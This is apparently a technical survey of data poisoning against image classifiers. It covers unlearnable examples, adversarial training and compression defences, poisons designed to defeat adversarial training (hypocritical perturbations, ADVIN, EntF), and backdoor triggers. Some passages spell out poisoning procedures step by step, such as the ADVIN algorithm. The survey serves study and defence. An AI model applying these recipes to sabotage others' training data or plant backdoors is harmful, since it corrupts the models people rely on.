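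### Why the clean images stay within reach

Fowl and colleagues tested a poisoned ResNet-18 on its own training images. It classified 99.99% of them correctly with the perturbations and 6.16% without. The clean images it misclassifies are adversarial examples for this network, since each lies within ε of a poisoned version that it classifies correctly. A network trained to give the same label throughout the ε-ball around each poisoned image would not make these mistakes.

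Tao and colleagues turned the observation into a theorem. It uses the ∞-Wasserstein distance to compare the clean distribution of labelled images, D, with the poisoned distribution, D̂. A transport plan specifies how to move the images in one distribution to form the other. The ∞-Wasserstein distance is the length of the longest move under the plan that makes this length as short as possible. Changing a label counts as an infinite distance, so images must keep their labels. The ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius ε around D therefore contains every distribution that a clean-label poisoner can produce by moving each image by at most ε.

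The theorem states that if D̂ is in this ball, then for every classifier F,

natural risk of F on D ≤ adversarial risk of F on D̂,

where the adversarial risk uses the same ε. The proof is short:

1. Take a clean image x with label y, and let x̂ be its poisoned version. The distance between them is at most ε.
2. Distance is the same in both directions, so x lies in the ball of radius ε around x̂. The perturbation δ = x − x̂, which undoes the poison, is one of those that adversarial training has to consider.
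3. The loss at one point in the ball can't exceed the highest loss in the ball, so L(F(x), y) ≤ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(F(x̂ + δ), y).
4. Average both sides over all images. The left side becomes the natural risk on clean data and the right side becomes the adversarial risk on poisoned data.

For a finite training set, the pairs in step 1 are the images before and after poisoning. For distributions, the pairs come from the transport plan. The argument does not depend on how the poisoner chose the perturbations, so it covers all three methods above and any other with the same limit. It also covers training sets in which only some images have changed.

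Tao and colleagues also show that the adversarial risk on D̂ equals the highest natural risk F has on any distribution in the ball around D̂. Each image can move to its own worst point independently of the others, so in the worst distribution every image is at its worst point. The clean distribution could be that one, so a defender who knows only the poisoned data and ε can't get a tighter bound.

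### What the bound leaves open

The bound is only useful if the adversarial risk on the poisoned data is small. If risk is measured as the error rate instead of the average loss, the theorem guarantees that natural accuracy on clean data is at least as high as robust accuracy on poisoned data. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks from 2017 to 2020 had robust accuracies of roughly 45% to 57% even when trained on clean data. A guarantee at that level is far below the natural accuracy people want from a classifier. If adversarial training does much better than this guarantee against these poisons, the theorem explains only part of the success. A poisoner could also look for perturbations that keep the adversarial risk high, which the theorem does not rule out.

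A second gap is generalisation. The trainer has a finite set of poisoned images, and a low adversarial risk on them guarantees only that the network will do well on the clean versions of those images. It may still do poorly on new photographs, as robust overfitting shows. Tao and colleagues leave a generalisation bound for this setting to future work.

PGD also does not compute the true maximum, so the measured adversarial risk can be too low. In principle, the clean image could be a high-loss point that PGD missed.

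Finally, the defender has to choose ε without knowing the poisoner's budget. If the defender's budget is smaller, the clean image may lie outside the ball, in which case step 2 of the proof fails. If it is larger, the bound still holds but is looser, and the network loses more natural accuracy than necessary.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tao and colleagues analyze an artificial example in which every accuracy has an exact formula. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature has mean y and d weak features each have mean ηy, all with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ. The attacker and the defender can each shift any feature by up to ε = 2η.

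A linear classifier adds up the features with weights w and predicts the sign of the total. Writing μ = (1, η, …, η) for the averages, the total multiplied by y has mean w·μ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, so the accuracy is

Φ( w·μ / (σ‖w‖₂) ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. Ordinary training on plentiful data finds weights proportional to the averages in the training set.

When σ = 1, η = 0.01 and d = 30,000, each weak feature is almost useless alone. Together, the weak features contribute dη² = 3 to w·μ, three times as much as the strong feature. On clean data, w·μ = 1 + 3 = 4 and ‖w‖₂ = √(1 + 3) = 2, so the accuracy is Φ(2), or 97.7%.

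A poisoner can shift each weak feature by 0.02 against the label, which changes its average from 0.01y to −0.01y. Ordinary training then gives the weak features negative weights. On clean test data, the weak features now outweigh the intact strong feature, so w·μ = 1 − 3 = −2 and accuracy falls to Φ(−1), or 15.9%.

Adversarial training sets the weights on the weak features to zero. Suppose the defender gives one of these features a weight of −0.01. On the poisoned data, this adds 0.0001 to the average total. But the simulated attacker can shift the feature by 0.02 and subtract 0.0002, for a net decrease of 0.0001. A positive weight of the same size would lower the total further. The classifier therefore relies on the strong feature alone, and its accuracy is Φ(1), or 84.1%.

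| Training data | Training | Strong weight | Each weak weight | Accuracy on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ordinary | 1 | 0.01 | 97.7% |
| Weak features reversed | Ordinary | 1 | −0.01 | 15.9% |
| Weak features reversed | Adversarial | 1 | 0 | 84.1% |
| Weak features strengthened | Ordinary | 1 | 0.03 | 97.1% |
| Weak features strengthened | Adversarial | 0.98 | 0.01 | 97.7% |

Adversarial training on clean data would also give 84.1% accuracy, because a budget of 0.02 is enough to reverse the weak features' average of 0.01. Ignoring the weak features lowers accuracy by 13.6 percentage points, and the reversing poison doesn't lower it further.

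The last two rows of the table describe a poisoner who shifts the weak features towards the label, much as error-minimising noise does. A model trained ordinarily then relies on these features too heavily. Adversarial training simulates an attacker who reduces the inflated average of 0.03 by 0.02, which leaves 0.01, the true value.

The example explains adversarial poisons well but error-minimising noise poorly. With σ = 1, the strengthening poison lowers accuracy by at most about 3.5 percentage points, however many weak features there are. Real networks lose far more, probably because they do not combine all the features as the ideal linear classifier does. Tao and colleagues cite research on simplicity bias, the tendency of a network to learn the easiest predictive pattern and neglect the rest.

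### Measurements on CIFAR-10

Tao and colleagues then tested six poisons on a ResNet-18, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for both the poisoner and the defender. The first is Learning to Confuse (Feng et al., 2019), which trains a separate network to generate the noise. The next two are adversarial perturbations towards a fixed wrong class and "hypocritical" perturbations that lower the loss of a trained network. The other three are versions of these two that use one shared pattern per class, and a random pattern for each class. The table gives accuracy on clean test images after ordinary training, training with random noise added to each image, and PGD-AT with seven steps.

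| Training data | Ordinary | Random noise | PGD-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.62% | 94.26% | 85.18% |
| Learning to Confuse | 15.76% | 17.10% | 82.84% |
| Adversarial | 15.70% | 17.32% | 84.18% |
| Hypocritical | 61.35% | 63.36% | 86.74% |
| Adversarial, one pattern per class | 9.40% | 10.52% | 86.37% |
| Hypocritical, one pattern per class | 13.58% | 14.37% | 83.18% |
| Random, one pattern per class | 10.12% | 27.56% | 84.57% |

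PGD-AT stayed within about 2.4 percentage points of its clean-data accuracy on every poison. Each result comes from a single training run, so the differences between rows may not be meaningful, including the two cases in which poisoned data gave a slightly better result than clean data. But the overall effect is much too large to be chance.

Random noise with the same budget raised accuracy by about two points or less, except against the random patterns. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that any disturbance of the images would counteract the poison. The protection comes from training on the worst perturbation within the budget, as the theorem requires.

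Other groups got similar results with their own poisons. Fowl and colleagues measured 83.01% accuracy after adversarial training on their class-targeted poisons, and Huang and colleagues measured about 85% with error-minimising noise. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) offers a reason for the second result. The noise makes the loss small at the poisoned image, but PGD can find nearby points where the loss is high, so the network still has something to learn from.

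The defence also worked when Tao and colleagues trained networks to predict how far an image had been rotated, a task that needs no class labels. Poisoning degraded the features these networks learned, and adversarial training largely reversed the damage.

### Choosing the defender's budget

The theorem requires a training budget at least as large as the poisoner's, but in practice a smaller one is often enough and reduces natural accuracy less. Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with four different budgets on poisons that all used 8/255. The table includes two poisons not discussed above. Autoregressive noise can be generated without access to the rest of the dataset, and the game-theoretic poison is based on a model of the poisoner and trainer as players who move in turn.

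| Training data | AT, 8/255 | AT, 6/255 | AT, 4/255 | AT, 2/255 | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.10% | 87.54% | 89.77% | 91.95% | 94.45% |
| Error-minimising | 84.57% | 85.42% | 84.29% | 52.81% | 24.17% |
| Adversarial | 82.70% | 85.48% | 88.14% | 22.48% | 11.21% |
| Autoregressive | 84.54% | 87.09% | 89.81% | 92.45% | 17.41% |
| Game-theoretic | 84.37% | 86.54% | 71.21% | 17.66% | 12.04% |

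A training budget of 6/255 beat one equal to the poisoner's on all four poisons. With budgets below 6/255, the outcome depended on the poison. Training at 2/255 almost completely removed the effect of autoregressive noise but left the network at 22.48% accuracy on adversarial poisons. A defender who doesn't know which poison is in the data therefore has little reason to go far below the poisoner's budget. Tao and colleagues found the same thing with ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.5, where the defender's best budget was about 0.4 for adversarial and hypocritical patterns shared by a class, 0.25 for the versions made for each image, and 0.1 for random patterns.

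Adversarial training can still limit the damage when the poisoner exceeds the defender's budget, although the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Huang and colleagues raised their noise to 24/255 while the defender stayed at 8/255, and accuracy fell only to 79%. Matching the poisoner's budget doesn't guarantee high accuracy either, since the adversarial risk may stay high. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a poison that limits PGD training to 74.5% accuracy, and Zhu and colleagues built one that limits it to 70.56% at 8/255.

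The shape of the allowed set can matter as much as its size. In one experiment, Tao and colleagues used images with a handwritten digit stacked on top of a photograph. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. A network trained normally learned only the digits, so its accuracy was 49.1% when the test digits were random, no better than guessing between two classes. Earlier researchers had applied adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 over the whole image, which gave 51.6%. Tao and colleagues instead let the simulated attacker change the digit completely but not the photograph, which gave 91.2%. They could do this only because they knew which part of the image contained the shortcut.

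### The price, and when it is worth paying

On CIFAR-10, PGD-AT lowers natural accuracy by about nine percentage points compared with ordinary training on clean data, and it requires more computation. The loss can be much larger on harder datasets. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose ImageNet accuracy with clean data drops from 76.13% to 47.91% under adversarial training, and they expect poisoned data to make the drop worse. The newer ImageNet models on RobustBench lose much less, but at a budget of 4/255, half the budget of most of these poisons.

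If the entire training set is poisoned, 47.91% accuracy would still be far better than the 1.45% that ordinary training gave on poisoned ImageNet with a smaller network. But most people who scrape data collect some clean data too. Huang and colleagues poisoned different shares of CIFAR-10 and compared ordinary training on the mixture with training on the clean part alone.

| Share of images poisoned | Whole mixture | Clean part only |
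|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.38% | 93.75% |
| 40% | 93.10% | 92.56% |
| 60% | 91.90% | 89.77% |
| 80% | 86.85% | 84.30% |
| 100% | 19.93% | – |

The poison acts as if it had removed most of the information in the images it touches, and the network learns from the other images. Fowl and colleagues found the same for adversarial poisons. With 90% of the images poisoned, ordinary training reached 85.34% accuracy, slightly above the 83.01% that adversarial training reached on fully poisoned data. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training is therefore worthwhile only if less than about a tenth of the images are clean. Adding extra clean data, where it is available, is itself a remedy. Tao and colleagues found that it improved both ordinary and adversarial training on photographs of house numbers, and they recommend combining it with adversarial training.

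A poisoner who controls all the images of one class can make that class unlearnable even if everything else is clean, and these averages don't show that. When Huang and colleagues poisoned only the birds in CIFAR-10, the network failed on birds and classified the other nine classes about as well as before. They also poisoned the photographs of 50 people in a face-recognition dataset of more than 10,000 people. The trained model recognised those 50 people 16% of the time and everyone else 86% of the time. Fowl and colleagues lowered accuracy on the poisoned people to 8% with adversarial poisons. Someone who alters every photograph they post is in the same position as those 50 people. To recover a few such faces, a scraper would have to accept slower training on the whole dataset and lower accuracy for everyone.

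The face result shows only limited protection, because many systems compare two faces using features from a trained network and do not need to have seen either person before. When Huang and colleagues tested this kind of comparison, the model still performed well on the 50 people because the clean faces had taught it useful features. The comparison failed only when they poisoned the entire training set.

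### Cheaper remedies

The usual forms of data augmentation do little to restore accuracy. On adversarial poisons, Fowl and colleagues tried blurring images, cutting out patches, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. None of these brought accuracy above 16%. Adding noise to the training gradients, a method from privacy research, resulted in 24.61% accuracy.

Defences designed for availability poisoning work much better. One is to compress the images before training, by saving them as low-quality JPEG files, converting them to greyscale or reducing the number of brightness levels. JPEG compression discards fine detail, including much of a faint pattern spread over the image. UEraser (2023) uses strong augmentations, such as shuffling the colour channels. D-VAE uses a generative model to clean the images before training. Zhu and colleagues compared these defences on the same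 poisons, again with a ResNet-18 and a poisoning budget of 8/255.

| Remedy | Clean | Error-minimising | Autoregressive | Game-theoretic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.45% | 24.17% | 17.41% | 12.04% |
| Mixup | 95.83% | 27.22% | 16.24% | 12.13% |
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | 85.10% | 84.57% | 84.54% | 84.37% |
| Compression | 82.71% | 82.78% | 82.79% | 83.10% |
| UEraser | 93.28% | 91.41% | 93.32% | 85.39% |
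| D-VAE | 93.29% | 91.42% | 91.11% | 90.58% |

Compression recovers nearly as much accuracy as adversarial training and requires no attack during training. Most of the remaining loss comes from damage to the images, since compressing clean data lowers accuracy equally. Milder compression is better in most cases. At a JPEG quality of 30 out of 100, models trained on the three poisons reached between 86.30% and 88.41% accuracy, higher than with adversarial training at 8/255. D-VAE came within four percentage points of ordinary training on clean data for all three poisons.

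For the first part of training, UEraser makes several randomly augmented copies of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. Like adversarial training, this is a min-max procedure, but the inner search runs over recolourings and distortions instead of an ε-ball. Such changes can be much larger than 8/255 and still leave the object recognisable, so the network is less likely to become insensitive to faint but genuine detail. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, note that UEraser lengthens training on CIFAR-10 from 30 epochs to 200.

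Dang and colleagues tested UEraser on six poisons with their own training setup and got between 83.88% and 90.21% accuracy, compared with 91.93% on clean data. They also tried to improve on UEraser, which chooses augmentations at random from a short list, by using gradients to learn which of up to 18 operations most increased the loss of a network trained on error-minimising noise. The learned policy reached 80.0% on that noise, less than UEraser's 83.88%. It transferred poorly to some other poisons, with 54.95% on one and 22.10% on autoregressive noise, where UEraser reached 89.36%. The search had found weaknesses specific to the poison it was tuned on, so UEraser's broad fixed list was the safer choice.

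None of these remedies has a guarantee like the theorem of Tao and colleagues. Compression works only if it destroys the planted pattern, and a poisoner can design a pattern that survives. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) describes a poison aimed at networks that start from pretrained ImageNet weights. It kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 near chance across a broad range of JPEG quality settings and weakened only at a quality of 10, where compression visibly damages the pictures. But adversarial training, whose guarantee has a loose bound, does not always do better in practice. On the poison that held it to 70.56% accuracy, Zhu and colleagues reached 81.35% with compression and 84.86% with D-VAE.

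## Poisons designed to defeat adversarial training

Most of the poisons in the previous section target ordinary training. A poisoner who expects the victim to use PGD-AT might want to lower the model's natural accuracy, for example to make photographs useless to a scraper. The poisoner might instead want to lower the model's robust accuracy, which adversarial training is usually meant to improve. A model with poor robust accuracy can still classify unaltered images well, so its owner may not discover the damage until someone attacks it at test time.

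### Hypocritical perturbations

In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) lowered robust accuracy by making the training images easier to classify. They imagine an organisation that releases data for peer assessment but doesn't want competitors to build a robust model from it.

The hypocritical perturbations in the previous section came from an ordinarily trained network. For this attack, Tao and colleagues used a slightly robust network, adversarially trained for ten epochs at a budget of 2/255. They then perturbed every CIFAR-10 training image within a budget of 8/255, using 100 steps of PGD to lower this network's loss, and left the labels unchanged.

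The artificial data from the previous section, with one strong feature and 30,000 weak ones, shows how the attack works. On clean data, the weak features average η = 0.01, and adversarial training at ε = 0.02 produces a classifier that ignores them. The poisoner shifts every feature by 0.02 towards the label, which raises the weak averages to 0.03. The simulated attacker can only undo this shift, so adversarial training on the poisoned data produces the same classifier as ordinary training on clean data, and that classifier relies on all the weak features.

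At test time the images are clean, so an attacker with a budget of 0.02 can reverse the weak features again. The accuracies below are for a noise level of σ = 1.

| Training data | Training budget | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.02 | 84.1% | 83.6% |
| Hypocritical | 0.02 | 97.7% | 15.6% |
| Hypocritical | 0.03 | 84.1% | 83.6% |

The poison improves natural accuracy because the weak features help on unaltered images, so measuring natural accuracy would not expose it. Measuring robust accuracy on held-out images would not expose it either if those images came from the same poisoned source. Their weak features would be just as inflated, so the measured robust accuracy would be 97.7%.

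Tao and colleagues prove that shifting the features against the label does not cause this problem, as long as ε is at least η/2 and less than 1/2.

The results on CIFAR-10 follow the same pattern. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 after PGD-AT, averaged over three runs, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack. The poisons, PGD-AT and AutoAttack all use a budget of 8/255.

| Poison | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
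|---|---|---|
| None | 82.17% | 46.99% |
| Learning to Confuse | 81.25% | 44.79% |
| Error-minimising | 83.67% | 47.25% |
| Adversarial | 77.35% | 46.13% |
| Hypocritical | 88.07% | 35.44% |

Hypocritical perturbations lowered robust accuracy by 11.55 percentage points and raised natural accuracy by 5.90. Older poisons, designed for ordinary training, changed robust accuracy by about two points at most. Hypocritical perturbations had the same effect on CIFAR-100, images of house numbers and a reduced version of ImageNet, and they worked on five network architectures other than the one used to generate them. They are less effective against ordinary training, where they lowered natural accuracy only from 94.23% to 75.92%.

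### How large a training budget is enough

In the artificial example, the trainer can defeat the poison by raising the training budget to ε + η, or 0.03. The simulated attacker can then reduce the weak features' inflated averages to zero, so the model gains nothing by using them. Tao and colleagues prove that with any smaller budget, the classifier still relies on every weak feature.

Real images have no single value of η, but a budget of 2ε is enough for any data and any poison of size ε. The proof uses the triangle inequality. Let x be a clean image and x + p its poisoned version, where ‖p‖ ≤ ε. A test-time attacker can move x to any point x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The distance from the poisoned image to that point is

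‖(x + δ) − (x + p)‖ = ‖δ − p‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + ‖p‖ ≤ 2ε.

So the ball of radius 2ε around the poisoned image contains the whole ball of radius ε around the clean one. The highest loss in the larger ball is at least as high as the highest loss in the smaller ball. Averaging over the training set gives

adversarial risk at ε on clean data ≤ adversarial risk at 2ε on poisoned data.

This extends the 2021 bound from natural risk to adversarial risk. It has the same weakness, because networks rarely achieve low adversarial risk at 16/255 on CIFAR-10.

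The best budget in practice was somewhat below 2ε. PGD-AT at 14/255 restored robust accuracy to 48.63%, about the same as with clean data, and left natural accuracy at 80.00%. TRADES did best at 12/255, with 47.83% robust accuracy and 79.63% natural accuracy. Adding data augmentation to training at 8/255 helped much less. Blurring was the most effective augmentation, with 40.07% robust accuracy.

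A trainer who uses the larger budget loses the extra natural accuracy that the poison provided and must train several models to find the right budget. They also need a reason to suspect poisoning, since 88.07% natural accuracy looks like an unusually successful run.

### Inducing noise with a larger budget

*Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) presents ADVIN, a poison that reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51.71% to 0.57% under a 20-step PGD attack. ADVIN could change each pixel value by up to 32/255, about an eighth of the full brightness range, while the trainer and the test-time attacker were each limited to 8/255. Wang and colleagues maintain that a perturbation of 32/255 doesn't alter what the image shows.

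They reasoned that poisons made on an ordinary network consist of non-robust features, which adversarial training discards, so a poison that survives must contain robust features, such as those an adversarially trained network uses. They tested this at 32/255 by perturbing each image towards a wrong class. Perturbations from an ordinary network had almost no effect, while those from an adversarially trained network lowered robust accuracy from about 50% to about 30%.

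The choice of wrong class also mattered. Adversarial training resisted the poison if each image had its own randomly chosen class, or the class the network found least or most likely among the wrong ones. It failed if all images of a class moved towards the same wrong class, different for each original class. ADVIN uses the next class in the list and works as follows:

1. Start with an untrained network and a random perturbation for every image.
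2. Run 60 steps of PGD on each image to make the network predict the next class. A dog moves towards "frog", for example.
3. Adversarially train the network for 30 updates on the poisoned images, labelled with the class they are moving towards.
4. Repeat until the network assigns 99% of the poisoned images to that class, then release them with their original labels.

The dog images carry robust frog features under the label "dog". Deer come before dogs in the list, so the deer images carry dog features under the label "deer", and a model trained on these images tends to mistake real dogs for deer. Much of the damage came from training the source network together with the poison, which gave a robust accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 31.4% when the network was trained in advance.

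The victim's robust accuracy on its poisoned training images was over 95%, but its natural accuracy on clean test images was 56.52%. The 2021 bound does not rule this out, because the training budget was a quarter of the poisoner's. Wang and colleagues also varied the training budget.

| Training budget | Clean data, natural | Clean data, PGD | ADVIN, natural | ADVIN, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 90.17% | 41.05% | 22.16% | 0% |
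| 8/255 | 85.14% | 51.71% | 56.52% | 0.57% |
| 16/255 | 67.94% | 52.54% | 67.36% | 44.25% |
| 32/255 | 34.50% | 29.38% | 32.53% | 27.83% |

Adversarial training with half the poison's perturbation budget already recovers most of the accuracy it would reach on clean data. But training at 16/255 instead of 8/255 lowers natural accuracy by about 17 points, even on clean data. A poisoner with a large budget can therefore force the trainer to choose between a poisoned model and a much less accurate one.

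### Robust unlearnable examples

A person protecting their photographs wants to lower natural accuracy. Ordinary error-minimising noise fails at this under adversarial training, so *Robust Unlearnable Examples* proposes noise that keeps the loss small even after PGD has moved the image. Its objective adds a simulated trainer to the one for error-minimising noise:

min over θ of E[ min over ‖u‖ ≤ ε_p of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε_d of L(θ, x + u + δ, y) ].

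Here u is the poison, ε_p is its budget, δ is the perturbation adversarial training would add, and ε_d is the training budget the poisoner expects. The poisoner looks for a point near x where the loss is low everywhere within ε_d of that point.

This can work only if ε_p is larger than ε_d. Otherwise the simulated trainer can undo the poison with δ = −u, as in the proof of the 2021 bound, so the inner maximum is never below the loss on the clean image. In the experiments, noise designed for a training budget half the size of the poison budget gave the most consistent protection.

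The noise also has to remain effective after the random crops and flips that most trainers apply, so the poisoner averages the loss over several random transformations at every step. Without this averaging, a network adversarially trained at 4/255 reached 89.41% accuracy, about the same as with clean data. The simulation increases the time needed to generate noise for CIFAR-10 on one graphics processor to 22.6 hours, compared with 0.4 hours for ordinary error-minimising noise.

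The table gives the natural accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a poison budget of 8/255. The robust noise is designed for a training budget of 4/255.

| Training budget | Clean data | Error-minimising | Robust error-minimising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 94.66% | 13.20% | 27.09% |
| 2/255 | 92.37% | 71.43% | 30.69% |
| 3/255 | 90.90% | 87.71% | 35.80% |
| 4/255 | 89.51% | 88.62% | 48.16% |

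Doubling both budgets, to 16/255 for the poison and 8/255 for training, gave similar results, with natural accuracy falling from 84.79% to 36.37%. At these budgets, smoothing each training image with a 3 × 3 averaging filter before adversarial training raised natural accuracy to 68.70%, compared with 74.74% for filtered clean images. The noise's effect also depended on the victim's architecture. With budgets of 8/255 for the poison and 4/255 for training, it barely affected DenseNet-121, which reached 81.48% with the poison and 83.27% without it.

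Tao and colleagues ran the published code against adversarial training at 8/255, equal to the poison's budget. Natural accuracy was 85.63%, higher than on clean data, but the noise reduced robust accuracy under AutoAttack to 33.09%. Their own hypocritical perturbations, with the same averaging over transformations, reduced it about as much, to 32.79%, and took 36 minutes to generate.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that robust error-minimising noise and a later variant work only when the training budget is less than half the poison budget. The 48.16% in the table comes from a training budget of exactly half, so the limit is approximate. A trainer who suspects such a poison can usually avoid its effect by training at a higher budget, though this usually lowers natural accuracy.

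### Entangled features

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, lowered natural accuracy without giving the poison a larger perturbation budget than the training. With both budgets at 8/255, their attack, EntF, reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model by 13.31 percentage points, seven times as much as earlier methods. This figure presumably applies to a fully poisoned training set, since they tested partial poisoning separately as a harder case.

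EntF makes classes harder to tell apart by making images from different classes share features. It passes each image through an adversarially trained reference network, records the network's internal activations, and averages them within each class to get that class's centroid. EntF-push then changes each image to move its activations away from the centroid of its own class, while EntF-pull moves them towards the centroid of the nearest other class.

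According to Wen and colleagues, the poison lowers accuracy as much as discarding 83% of the training data would. Independent results from Tao and colleagues support the comparison. When they adversarially trained on clean subsets of CIFAR-10, natural accuracy fell by 11 points when they trained on a fifth of the images and by 18 points when they trained on a tenth.

EntF is consistent with the 2021 theorem because it keeps the adversarial risk on the poisoned data high, which makes the bound weak. For example, if a network has 50% robust accuracy on the poisoned images, the bound guarantees only 50% natural accuracy on their clean versions. A loss of 13.31 points from a typical baseline of about 85% leaves about 72%, well above that minimum.

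A one-feature example shows how a high adversarial risk can mislead the trainer. Suppose all cats are at −1.5 and all dogs at +1.5, and the poisoner and trainer both have a budget of 1. The classifier predicts "dog" above some threshold. On clean data, the balls around the two classes run from −2.5 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 2.5, so a threshold of 0 gives zero adversarial error.

The poisoner pulls the cats to −0.5 and the dogs to +0.5. The balls now run from −1.5 to 0.5 and from −0.5 to 1.5. Because they overlap, no threshold can separate them.

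| Threshold | Adversarial error, poisoned data | Natural error, clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |

The bound holds in every row, but thresholds of 1 and 2 score equally well under adversarial training, even though one classifies all clean images correctly and the other classifies every dog as a cat. Both score better than a threshold of 0, the best choice on clean data. EntF exploits the same weakness on real images, although it doesn't make the classes overlap this completely.

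A poisoner who relies on EntF has to guess how the victim will train. Zhu and colleagues report that EntF works against adversarial training with a large budget but does little against ordinary training or adversarial training with a small budget. Wen and colleagues describe a hybrid attack meant to poison ordinary and adversarial training at once, which suggests that they also saw a need to cover both.

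Newer attacks at equal budgets have not done much more damage. The 2026 poison of Zhu and colleagues, described in the previous section, lowers accuracy by 14.5 points compared with clean data. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* reports a drop of 21.5 points, but its baseline appears to be ordinary training on clean data, so the drop includes the accuracy that adversarial training would have lost anyway.

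### What happens when some data stays clean

These results all apply to a poisoner who controls the entire training set. That is realistic for an organisation releasing its own dataset, but not for one person whose photographs end up in a large scrape. The table shows the effect of leaving a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images clean. Robust accuracy is measured with 20-step PGD.

| Attack (poison budget, training budget) | Measure | All poisoned | One fifth clean | Clean fifth alone | All clean |
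|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypocritical (8/255, 8/255) | Robust | 37.61% | 43.66% | 37.99% | 50.63% |
| ADVIN (32/255, 8/255) | Robust | 0.57% | 37.92% | 35.15% | 51.71% |
| Robust error-minimising (8/255, 2/255) | Natural | 30.69% | 82.98% | 83.37% | 92.37% |
| Robust error-minimising (8/255, 4/255) | Natural | 48.16% | 88.09% | 79.41% | 89.51% |
| Robust error-minimising (16/255, 8/255) | Natural | 36.37% | 80.05% | 73.21% | 84.79% |

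Keeping a fifth of the training data clean is enough to undo most of the damage from ADVIN and from robust error-minimising noise. As in the previous section, the poisoned images don't help the trainer if training on the mixture works no better than training on its clean part alone.

By that standard, only robust error-minimising noise at 8/255 against training at 2/255 succeeds. In the other rows, the model learned something useful from the poisoned images. The largest gain in natural accuracy was 8.68 points, for robust noise at 8/255 against training at 4/255.

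Hypocritical perturbations lose their effect more slowly as the share of clean data grows. With 40% clean data, robust accuracy was 46.98%, which is 3.65 points lower than with fully clean data, and natural accuracy was 86.46%. Discarding the poisoned images would lower robust accuracy further, to 44.95%. So a saboteur who controls part of the data can make the model less robust, but a data owner with the same control can't make the images worthless for training.

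### Who moves last

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) that a better poison can't solve the data owner's problem, because the trainer acts second. Once someone has scraped a picture, its owner can't change the perturbation, but the trainer can keep the picture and try every training method invented later. In a test-time attack, by contrast, the attacker acts second, adapting to a model that the defender has already released.

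They tested this on Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that perturb photographs to hinder face recognition. Fawkes had been downloaded more than 500,000 times. Their system converted each picture into a list of features and identified a new face by finding the stored picture with the closest features. A standard model misidentified people who had perturbed all their online pictures 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for everyone else.

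A trainer can respond immediately because the perturbation tools are public. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran them on labelled pictures of other people and fine-tuned the model to recognise each person with or without the perturbation. The error rate for protected users then fell to that of the average user. This procedure resembles adversarial training but is easier because the perturbations don't adapt to the model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also trained a detector that recognised perturbed pictures with 99.8% precision and recall. A trainer could use it to discard those pictures if clean ones of the same person were available.

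A trainer can also wait for a newer model that the poison doesn't fool. The original Fawkes, released in July 2020, failed against nearly every model it didn't target. An update in April 2021 fooled several older models but not MagFace, a face-recognition model published a month earlier. LowKey fooled MagFace, but not a model that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built from CLIP, OpenAI's general-purpose image model. Switching to the new Fawkes didn't help people who had already posted pictures protected by the old one. When half of a user's pictures carried the old perturbation and half the new one, the error rate was only 6% on a model that the new version normally fooled every time.

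Most people already have unperturbed pictures online, so even a perfect poison would come too late to protect them. In tests by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, a single such picture greatly weakened the protection. A trainer could also choose to collect only pictures posted before the first poisoning tools existed. The researchers therefore recommend legal limits on face recognition instead of technical protection.

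Their experiments used curated datasets and protected one user at a time, which may have made the trainer's task easier than in practice. They also concede that a tool with secret randomness for each user might resist a trainer who adapts to it, although nobody had built one and it would still be vulnerable to future models. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation*, a later paper on unlearnable data, acknowledges that owners can't change their examples after release and that this may put them at a disadvantage.

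The argument is weaker for attacks on robust accuracy. A company that scrapes faces can see that its model fails to recognise certain people, so it has a reason to try something else. A trainer who receives hypocritical data sees higher natural accuracy than usual and may deploy the model without testing it further. Moving last helps such a trainer only if they test robust accuracy on images from a source the poisoner didn't control.

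## Backdoors planted through the training data

Tao and colleagues' bound does not protect against backdoors. It limits a model's natural risk, which is already low in a backdoored model because it misbehaves only when the trigger is present. The proof also assumes that labels are correct and that input changes stay within the defender's budget. A stop sign with a yellow square added and the label "speed limit" violates both assumptions.

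A different guarantee holds if the trigger fits inside the ε-ball used in training. Let x be a clean test image from any class except the attacker's target, and let τ be the change the trigger makes to it, with ‖τ‖ ≤ ε. If the model classifies every point within ε of x correctly, it also classifies x + τ correctly, and the backdoor fails on that image. The attack success rate is therefore at most one minus the model's robust accuracy on these images. For a typical PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, this only limits success to about half, and most triggers are too large for the guarantee to apply.

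### How far a trigger moves an image

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, divide triggers into patches, which replace a small region, and whole-image triggers, which alter the entire picture. If t is the trigger pattern, a patch produces the image

x̃ = (1 − m) · x + m · t,

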